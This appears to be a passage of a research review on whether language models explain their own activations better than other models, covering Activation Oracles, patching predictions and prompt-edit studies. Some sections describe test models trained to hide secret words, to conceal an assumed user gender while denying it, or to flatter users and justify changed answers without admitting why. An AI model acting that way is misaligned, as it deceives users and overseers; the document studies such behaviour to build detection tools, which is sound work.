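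One could test the alignment account directly by giving outsiders a better translation and checking whether the gap closes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes close to this test. Its explainers receive one activation from a target model and answer questions about the text that produced it, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. A trained adapter first converts the activation into several word-like vectors that the explainer can read. The adapter is first trained alone on reconstructing the original text, and then the explainer is trained to answer questions.

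When Llama-3.1-8B explained its own activations, its answers had a BERTScore of 0.379. BERTScore measures how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. On the same activations, Qwen3-4B, a model half the size, scored 0.369, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.388. Across several target models, the target usually explained its own activations slightly better than Qwen3-4B did. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* attributes this to a model's better alignment with its own activations, but judges the two kinds of explanation "largely comparable" overall.

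The explainer's ability to answer questions also transferred between target models. The researchers took a Qwen3-4B explainer trained to answer questions about Llama's activations, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for Qwen3-4B's own activations. It scored 0.347, compared with 0.344 for an explainer trained from the start on Qwen3-4B's activations. The frozen explainer evidently did not need to learn anything specific to the new target.

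These questions were about the input text, so they tested what an explainer can recover from an activation, not whether it can describe a computation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* calls its output a "representation readout rather than a causal or mechanistic explanation". Its results show that another model with a good projection can read a vector about as well as the model that produced it. The feature-description task also relies heavily on reading vectors, so a better projection might have brought Qwen closer to Llama on that task, but Li and colleagues did not report a pre-trained projection for Qwen.

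Li and colleagues themselves place great weight on alignment, and in an appendix they present activation similarity as a way to quantify privileged access. *Introspective Interpretability* (Belinda Li, 2026), a later post about this research programme, explains the link by arguing that a self-explainer can work in the representations it already uses and reuse its existing mechanisms for understanding language, while an external explainer has to learn an alignment and approximate those mechanisms.

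If privileged access means alignment, it is a matter of degree. Llama-3-8B then has almost as much privileged access to Llama-3.1-8B as Llama-3.1-8B has to itself, and researchers can increase the 70B model's access by fitting a projection. This definition is coherent and explains most of the scores. But under it, the hypothesis gives much weaker support to the view that explainers track the mechanism, because an explainer can have privileged access by sharing the target's vocabulary of directions.

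### Predicting the effects of patching

Activation patching could provide better evidence, because the labels record the effects of changing the target's computation. Li and colleagues used factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers (France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown). They divided the target's layers into four blocks. For each patch, they ran the target on a different sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", and averaged the activations at one token across the layers of one block. They then inserted this average at the same token in every layer of that block in the original run.

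An exact match required the explainer to predict correctly both whether the target's answer would change and what the resulting answer would be. For predicting whether the answer would change alone, Li and colleagues reported an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed changes.

They then trained further explainers with one piece of the input missing. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the target:

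| Explainer | Exact match | Changed or unchanged (F1) | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no inserted vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no layers | 65.0 | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no token position | 63.9 | 79.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

Qwen scored almost 10 points higher than Llama on exact match when predicting the effects of patching Qwen's activations, but Llama was the better explainer when Llama was the target. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one model is just better at the task. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed part of the target's input instead of patching its activations.

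The results without the inserted vector are harder to reconcile with the idea that the explainer reads the model's internals. Removing the vector lowered Qwen's exact match only from 64.0 to 59.9, and lowered Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2 when it explained itself. Without the vector, the prompt contains nothing from inside the target model, so the explainer has no information about what the researchers inserted. Yet Qwen without the vector still beat Llama with it, and kept more than half of its advantage. Similar activation spaces cannot explain that part of the advantage, since there is no vector to read.

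Each row is a separately trained explainer, so the drop of 4.1 points measures what the vector adds to the other inputs, not how much the original explainer relied on the vector. The inputs also overlap, since Llama could learn to recover the token and layers from the sentence and the vector with 98.7% accuracy. This would explain why removing the position or the layers alone made so little difference.

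The explainer probably relies partly on the position of the patch instead. Li and colleagues balanced the data to reduce this risk, but their published counts for the Llama target are still uneven. When the patch was on the original answer in the list of options, in layers 8 to 15, the output changed in 545 of 573 test cases. It changed in only 20 of 362 cases when the patch was on a word of the relation, such as "capital", in layers 16 to 23.

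A rule based only on these counts predicts, for each kind of token and each block of layers, whichever outcome was more common in training. It has to treat all the options other than the original answer alike, because identifying the answer to the other sentence requires the vector. On the 5,600 test cases, this rule is right 75% of the time and has an F1 score of 74.1. The trained Llama explainer, which also receives the sentence and the vector, scored 77.5.

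The rule can also account for the exact matches. Suppose an explainer follows it and always gets the target's original answer right. When it predicts a change, it names the option under the patch if that differs from the original answer, and otherwise guesses among the five remaining options. If patches on the other sentence's answer always switch the output to that answer, the explainer would get about 45% of cases exactly right. Llama without the vector scored 45.2%. The close match is partly luck, given the assumptions, but the estimate shows that an explainer can reach such a score with very little information about the target's internal computation.

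Such an explainer needs the target's original answer, and a copy of the target has an advantage in producing it. Qwen can process "Paris is the capital of" and arrive at the answer Qwen would give, even when that answer is wrong, whereas Llama has to predict Qwen's answer from the sentence. About half of the patches leave the output unchanged, and for those the explainer has to supply the original answer.

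Qwen may also be better at predicting whether a patch changes the answer because it can use its own confidence. A patch is more likely to change an answer if the target gave it only slightly more probability than the alternatives. An explainer that starts as a copy of Qwen could detect such a close decision while processing the sentence, without representing how information moves between layers. The experiments don't show whether Qwen does this, but it would be consistent with an advantage that remains after the vector is removed.

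Explainers could still be learning some of the model's mechanism. The 4.1 points Qwen gains from the vector are more than sampling error, and an explainer might gain them by working out what the inserted vector does to later layers. But it might equally recover "Rome" from the vector and recall that Rome is in Italy. When Qwen is the target, Li and colleagues report these ablations only with Qwen as the explainer, so it is unclear whether Llama gained anything from the same vector.

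### Whether the advantage amounts to self-knowledge

Qwen gets information that Llama lacks by running the sentence through its own weights, but that information is about Qwen's behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this distinction when discussing models that predict their own outputs. Simulating itself can give a model an advantage over outside observers, but this requires only the ordinary computation that produces the answer, not a representation of that computation.

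The definition in Li's post excludes simple self-simulation. It requires a model to explain itself better than a second model that has equivalent training and inference resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs, so the second model could get the same answers by running the first. In the patching experiment, Llama received Qwen's input but not Qwen's original answer. Adding that answer to Llama's prompt would be a simple control. If the gap closed, the advantage would have come from knowing what Qwen outputs.

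*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines introspection differently, as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, language models reasoned about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their outputs are. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing to meet this one.

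Llama's feature descriptions appear to fail it as well. A third party could get equally good descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3-8B, which has the same size and architecture and so takes the same compute to run. This shows that the descriptions don't depend on anything unique to the target. Meta released both models, but most models may have no such close relative, in which case a self-explainer would be the best explainer available. That practical advantage depends only on which explainers happen to exist.

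A self-explainer could fail both standards and still track the mechanism. If Llama-3-8B and its successor compute city features in the same way, both could use that computation to describe $v$, and neither would have an advantage. Comparing explainers can therefore fail to show that several of them track the mechanism. It can also make shared directions look like knowledge of the mechanism.

Li's post leaves open what happens inside a model when it explains itself. One possibility is that the model develops a coherent representation of itself, which it uses both to act and to describe its actions. Another is that models learn general functions for translating internal operations into words. The feature results fit the second possibility more easily. Llama-3-8B can translate the target model's vectors because its own are nearly the same, and the 70B model improves once a projection has converted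 them. A representation of itself would be of little use to either model in describing a different one.

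## The view that explainers read the input or use their own knowledge

A third view is that trained explainers mostly recover part of the target model's input from its activations and combine it with their own knowledge of the world to produce an answer. Their answers would then contain little about how the target model processed the text, even if they read its activations well.

Researchers can check for this with an input-only baseline, a model that answers the same questions from the text without the activations. If the baseline does as well as the explainer, the questions do not require the activations.

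### Answering from the text alone

Millicent Li and colleagues ran this baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Belinda Li's group, which ran the feature-description and patching experiments, is separate.) The trained explainer was Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a copy of the target model fine-tuned on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about the instructions given to a chatbot. LIT receives one layer's activations for every token of the input. The test questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a star's constellation. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

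In the baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the target model, received the original text and the question. An inversion model was then trained on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, and Llama received the rebuilt text instead of the original.

| Question | LIT, from activations | Llama, from the original text | Llama, from the rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
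| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Ministral-8B in place of Llama, the baseline did better than the explainer, at 0.68 against 0.61.

The rebuilt texts were nearly perfect, with a score of 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with the original. The best inversion model scored only 13 when it worked from a single activation. It usually kept the sentence structure but lost the key words. Llama still answered about 30% of the questions correctly from these poor copies.

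Although the averages are equal, LIT was clearly better on the two questions about athletes, which make up about two-thirds of the test set. Weighting each kind of question by its number of examples puts LIT ahead by roughly 71% to 66%. Li and colleagues note that their scoring penalises wordy answers, and LIT had learned to answer briefly, so this lead may have nothing to do with the activations.

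The baseline also has a limit that applies to any explainer built from its own target. Llama given the text is the target model, so it produces the same activations as it answers. The result therefore shows that LIT offered little beyond prompting the target model directly. It does not show whether LIT used the target model's processing, because LIT would give the same answers either way when the two models have the same knowledge. The inversion experiment shows only that LIT could have recovered the text.

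Later work suggests that text inversion is a very good strategy for such questions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) deliberately splits the task between two models. One rebuilds a text of up to 64 tokens from a single activation, and the other answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this approach scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA training and 0.423 for an Activation Oracle, a more general explainer described below. Part of that lead came from an extra round of training that rewarded rebuilt texts for supporting correct answers, with the same model as judge in training and testing. Without that round, the approach scored 0.458, about level with the trained explainers. All the questions were about the content of the text, so a high score could not reveal much about the target model's computation.

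### Facts that only one model knows

Millicent Li and colleagues used facts that only the target model had learned, to separate its knowledge from the explainer's. They invented people, gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews about them. The explainer never saw these texts. It received the target model's activations on a prompt containing a person's name and had to answer questions about that person.

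The dataset, PersonaQA, has a plain version in which the facts fit the names. In a later reconstruction, for example, Ahmed Hassan comes from Egypt. PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the same facts among the people, so Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses made-up names and facts.

| | Plain | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT, country of origin | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
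| Text-only baseline, country of origin | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LIT, average of six attributes | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Text-only baseline, average of six attributes | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

An explainer that recovers the name and guesses from it would produce this pattern. LIT's answers about a target model that had learned the shuffled facts also support this reading, because they matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones. For example, if asked about Ahmed Hassan, an explainer that guesses from the name would tend to answer "Egypt" even though the target model had learned "Italy".

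Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They fine-tuned the explainer on the Fantasy facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. An explainer that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero. LIT answered correctly 27% of the time, averaged over the six attributes. It scored 24% when both models had been trained on the facts, so training the target model on them did not improve the explainer's score. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version, so some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Even so, the explainer named fictional foods and countries that the target model had not been taught.

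The low scores in the original test are harder to interpret, because the facts may not have been in the activations. Li and colleagues checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. They used an enlarged Fantasy dataset, training the probe on 160 people and testing it on 40 others. It was right only about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common values. A model may well retrieve a person's favourite food only when it has to name it, and a prompt such as "My name is Ahmed Hassan" does not require that. If so, LIT's failure on the shuffled facts is better evidence about where the target model stores them than about how the explainer works. The reverse test avoids this problem, because the explainer reported facts that could not have come from the target model.

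The Fantasy version is also severe because the explainer has to output a made-up word it has never encountered. This would be hard even if the explainer could detect that the target model associated the person with something specific.

The study used models of about 8 billion parameters. Its only trained explainer was LIT, whose training questions all came from LatentQA. A larger explainer with more varied training might rely less on its own knowledge. Activation Oracles provide some evidence on this.

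### How Activation Oracles learn

Karvonen and colleagues trained Activation Oracles to answer any question about a set of activations. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target model and receives the activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle received activations from a passage of web text or chat and had to predict the words just before or after them. In another 336,000, it had to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The remaining 64,000 came from LatentQA and were questions about the instructions a chatbot was following, such as what tone it had to adopt.

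In all three tasks, the text determines the right answer. A review is positive or negative whatever the target model makes of it, and the words before a given point are the same for every model. Let $x$ be the text, $h$ the activations, $q$ the question and $y$ the label. The loss is then lowest when

$$p(y \mid h, q) = \sum_x P(x \mid h)\,P(y \mid x, q)$$

The first factor is the probability of each possible text given the activations, and the second is the probability of each label given that text. For example, suppose that, given an activation, the text is "Tokyo is crowded" with probability 0.7 and "Osaka is crowded" with probability 0.3. The best answer to "Does this text mention Tokyo?" is then "yes" with probability 0.7. The target model affects only the first factor, through how much of the text its activations preserve.

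The best possible oracle on these tasks therefore gives the same answers as one that recovers the input text from the activations (text inversion) and answers from it. Predicting nearby words rewards text inversion most directly, because half of those 600,000 examples ask for the preceding text, which the target model has already read. Karvonen and colleagues gave extra weight to classification examples with a single activation, because the oracle could solve many of these tasks by text inversion if it had activations for the whole sequence.

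However, the formula describes the oracle's answers but not how it arrives at them. If the target model represents "positive sentiment" as a direction, an oracle can read that direction without reconstructing any sentence. It may then learn to read directions in general, including ones that represent information the text does not contain.

In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues describe the subtler risk that an oracle makes an inference the target model did not make. The target model's activations might encode several clues about a user without the model having inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from could combine those clues itself and report "Irish".

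### Information that is not in the text

Text inversion cannot supply a word that the text does not contain, so Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to play the game Taboo by hinting at a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. They prompted each model for the word, took its activations, and asked the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They had trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the words in advance.

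In another test, the target model had learned to assume the user was a particular gender while denying that it had this information. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instructions in base64, a standard text encoding, so an oracle that recovered the prompt could in principle have decoded them.

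Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt PersonaQA-Shuffled, in which the names give no clue to the facts. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained copy of the target model to about 14% with a fully trained oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target, the oracle reached 35%, although the choice of training tasks made no clear difference there. These scores may be low because the target models' own knowledge was fragile and only weakly represented in their activations. The targets answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy, but were right only about 55% of the time when the same questions required a yes or a no.

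Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, obtained much higher scores with Qwen3-8B and five secret words. An oracle trained on the original model named the word in 93% of cases when the target model was giving a hint. Here the oracle received activations from the hint itself, so it could have recovered the clue and solved it as a human player would. But recovery stayed strong when the target model was producing controlled text with little or no information about the word, which a clue-solving oracle could not have managed. (Oracles trained on the altered models were worse at naming those models' words.)

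Results like these rule out the simplest form of the view, in which an explainer has only the text and its own knowledge. But reading a secret word is much simpler than describing a computation. The fine-tuned model seems to keep "moon" active even on unrelated prompts, so an oracle only has to name the concept that doesn't belong. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the likely reason such secrets are easy to find, and tests oracles on ordinary behaviour, which has no such out-of-place concept.

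In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". For thousands of such cases, an investigating model edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to predict the effect of an edit. One version of the predictor saw only the transcript. Others could also use an Activation Oracle, SAE features or a natural language autoencoder, an explainer that learns by reconstructing activations from its own descriptions.

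None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For the autoencoder, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The transcript already contained the parameter names and the wrong answer, but not the fact that the names had caused the answer. A tool that mostly restates the text cannot supply that fact. Another possible explanation is that the causal link is visible only in the model's weights, not in its activations.

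### Vague and invented answers

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. The researchers also designed three tasks in which text inversion could not help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

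In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of the answer. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another task, the target model changed its answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell these justifications from sincere ones.

The last of the three used problems with missing information, such as one about a swimming pool that doesn't give the pool's length and width. The researchers found short fragments, like "No, because it's a", that occur in the target model's reasoning on both complete and incomplete problems. The target model's state should differ between the two even though the words are the same. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

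Oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack. Jakkli and colleagues then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. Some of the oracles' answers changed correctly, but mostly by repeating a keyword from just before that point. An activation carries information about earlier words as well as its own, so an oracle can reflect such an edit in its answer by recovering a little more of the text.

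The oracle's own knowledge was a problem in a case study of topics that Chinese models censor. When asked whether the target model was hiding something about the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle could answer from its own pretraining. On some prompts, it revealed more without activations than with them. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation also ask the oracle each question without activations.

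Like oracles, natural language autoencoders invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in their explanations.

Part of the poor result may come from how the oracles were scored. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which pushes their accuracy towards chance. But the probability they give to "Yes" can still be higher when "Yes" is correct. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user,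 the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.60 on their own version of the task, using 20 prompts.

Bauer and colleagues also found that they could filter out invented answers simply by asking the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed. On a Taboo task, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers agreed, which happened in only about a fifth of cases, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time.

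### Changing the training data and the evaluation

Bauer and colleagues traced much of the vagueness to LatentQA. Its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not preserve, so the oracle learns to reconstruct the text from the activations when it can and guess otherwise. Their replacement starts from the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits each chain into two parts and writes a question about the second, which the oracle has to answer from the activations of the first. They instruct Sonnet to choose questions that are hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

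For the first time in this line of training, many of the labels depend on what the target model goes on to do. This design makes text inversion less useful but does not rule it out, because an oracle is a copy of the target model. It could recover the first part of the reasoning, continue it much as the target would, and answer from its own continuation.

They made three smaller changes. The oracle predicted nearby words in text written by the target model instead of text from web pages, received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and received them at twice the strength.

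AObench, a set of eleven tasks, measures the effect. Some tasks come from earlier work, including Taboo, backtracking and problems with missing information. Others test whether the oracle's answers are specific, whether it invents details, and whether it can predict the answer a model would give if interrupted mid-reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new recipe 0.435. Replacing LatentQA alone raised the score to 0.310, about a third of the total gain. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and a combined score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

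Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and the usability gains substantial. Even when trained on narrow tasks, their oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

One AObench task gives the oracle identical words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Bauer and colleagues consider it a relatively clean test and report a considerable improvement on it. Passing the test shows that the oracle uses more than the words at the point of measurement. But as with the edited reasoning, the oracle could pass by recovering the earlier text, which differs between the contexts.

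They also report contrary evidence from the backtracking task, where the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score is higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered the same question from the full text. However, only the oracle had been trained for such questions, so a fairer comparison is with a model that has the same training but receives text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and found that the text-based model performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not treat the result as strong evidence.

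Even a solid result of that kind would be ambiguous, because the text-only model was a copy of the target model and would compute much the same activations when given the text. The comparison is more informative when the target model has learned something that was absent from its original version, as in Taboo or PersonaQA-Shuffled. A text-only copy of the original model then cannot find the answer, so any advantage the oracle has over it must come from the activations.

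## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Researchers can use a different model as the control instead of a text-only copy of the target model. Suppose models A and B train on the same examples of A's behaviour and then answer new questions about A. If A does better, it must have used something the examples don't contain, such as its own internal state.

This reasoning assumes that B can learn from the examples as well as A can. A might explain itself better just because it is more capable, so researchers usually run the test with the roles reversed too. If each model explains itself better than the other model explains it, a difference in general ability can't account for both results.

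### Predicting one's own behaviour

In the test used in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model counts as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly but a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

Their questions were about short hypothetical responses. For example, a model had to predict the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets, then tested it on questions from six others.

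Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. Memorised facts probably don't explain the gap either, since before training the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer would.

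The models also learned something about how often the target would give its most likely answer, although each training example gave only the answer itself. After Llama was trained on its own behaviour, its predictions on one task came much closer to the true frequencies of its answers, with the average error falling from 23.0 to 8.7. Training another model on Llama's behaviour reduced that error only to 21.3.

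Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out "Fuji" internally and then picking out the "u". A model can't compose a whole story this way before giving a one-word answer, which would explain why the models failed on questions about longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

The model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared when the questions were about what influenced its answers. Llama was trained to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, and it was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. This null result matters more for trained explainers than the positive results do, because people want explainers to identify what caused an answer rather than properties such as its second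 character.

### Removing a hint from an exam question

Li and colleagues, who also ran the feature-description and patching experiments, got a different result on hints. In their input-ablation experiment, each multiple-choice question included a hint naming a random option. As with patching, the explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, this time without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The scores below are percentages of exact matches.

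| Explainer | Explaining Qwen3-8B | Explaining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.6 | 18.2 |

Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, so the privileged access hypothesis, as Li and colleagues word it, fails for Llama. They instead compare each explainer's scores on the two models, and each did better on itself than on the other. They prefer this comparison because Llama was a weak explainer of both models, and comparing an explainer only with itself holds its ability constant.

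But that comparison changes the target, and one target may be easier to predict than the other. Suppose Qwen usually answers correctly when the hint is removed, while Llama makes more mistakes. An explainer that knows the correct answers will then predict Qwen's answers more accurately than Llama's, whether or not the explainer is itself Qwen.

A simple model separates these effects. Let the score of explainer $E$ on target $T$ be the sum of the explainer's skill $a_E$, the target's predictability $c_T$, and a bonus $b$ that applies only when a model explains itself:

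$$s(E,T) = a_E + c_T + b\,\mathbf{1}[E = T]$$

Skill and predictability both cancel if we add the two self-explanation scores and subtract the other two. With Q for Qwen and L for Llama,

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(Q,Q) + s(L,L) - s(Q,L) - s(L,Q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(62.7 + 18.2 - 33.1 - 14.6) = 16.6$$

On this reading, Qwen is the better explainer by 31.5 points and is easier to explain by 13.0 points. After accounting for both differences, a model still scores 16.6 points higher when it explains itself.

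The estimated bonus depends on the assumption that an easy target helps every explainer equally, which is doubtful here because Llama hardly learned the task. After training, it scored 18.2 when explaining itself, below the 21.0 it got without any training. It named the right answer 24.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing among four options. An explainer that can't do the task gains little from an easy target, and this alone could make the estimated bonus too large.

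The simpler half of the task, predicting only whether the answer changes, gives better evidence. Training did help Llama here, raising its F1 score on itself from 45.5 to 58.2. It scored 52.4 on Qwen, while Qwen scored 73.4 on itself and 59.4 on Llama. The same formula gives a bonus of 9.9 points, though Qwen was still slightly better than Llama at explaining Llama.

Self-simulation could produce this bonus too. The explainers received the question and the hint but not the target's answer. A copy of Qwen can answer the question itself, once with the hint and once without, and compare the results.

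### Ordinary behaviour in place of planted hints

A hint is an artificial case with one known cause and one known effect. Karvonen and colleagues wanted more varied questions for *Would this change your answer?*, the study in which interpretability tools failed to help an outside model predict the effects of prompt edits. They also used the prompt-edit experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour.

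Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts from prompts mostly taken from real chatbot conversations. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs in new responses. Another model judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

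Each label comes from one experiment, which tests the claim that a particular edit would substantially change the rate of the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. The researchers discard claims with results in between. In the randomNum case, renaming the parameters cut Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits worth testing.

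These labels don't depend on the investigator's judgement about causes. A weak investigator may find less interesting behaviours or test worse ideas, but the measured change in behaviour is still valid. For the evaluation set, the researchers also filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from "Sarah" to "Anna".

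Two target models were trained on these claims, with about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Each was given its own transcript and a claim, and answered yes or no. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, so that model could have improved just by learning from a stronger one. To avoid this, Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself.

Both models then faced hints, which the training had not targeted. Some hints were a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Others were cues in exam questions, such as a professor's supposed view. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions from the same transcripts, without training on the target. Half of the cases in each test were positive, so accuracy follows from the published true and false positive rates:

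| Target and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in all four cases, but only one of the trained models beat Opus. The larger model's accuracy understates what it learned, because it rarely answered "yes", although it gave "yes" a higher probability when that was the correct answer. On new investigations, including some with prompts from a source not used in training, both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus.

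Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, using the investigator's full reports as labels, but this worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at identifying whether a hint had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus at 0.64, but the smaller model did not improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific experiments whose supposed results were often wrong.

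The difference in labels may explain this gap. A yes-or-no label records what the target did, while a report also includes the investigator's theory of why. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these theories to be partly wrong. A model trained on reports can learn to write like an investigator, naming causes and giving precise percentages, without learning to predict what the experiments would show. But the gap may also exist because open-ended explanation is harder and the models had fewer examples of it.

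To test whether a model predicts itself better than another model can, Karvonen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pair Li and colleagues had used for hints. They trained both models on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and separate copies of both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself on the roughly 1,400 to 1,500 test claims about each.

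One possible reason for the null result is that training changes the model, so the explainer is no longer identical to the model it explains. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost the same, but its predictions were no better.

### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why they found no advantage where Li and colleagues did. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found none on hints, or that it may take more data to appear when the questions are varied. A model might have to learn how the target usually behaves before it can benefit from signals about its own state. With hints, the usual behaviour is simple to learn, so the benefit could appear sooner. The second suggestion doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage,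 because their questions were also narrow.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Karvonen and colleagues compared two explainers on the same target, while Li and colleagues compared how well a single explainer did on different targets. In comparisons of two explainers on the same target, both studies found that Llama had no advantage in explaining itself. They disagree only about Qwen, which beat Llama by 62.7 to 14.6 on Qwen's own hint outcomes but did not beat it on the CHIVE claims.

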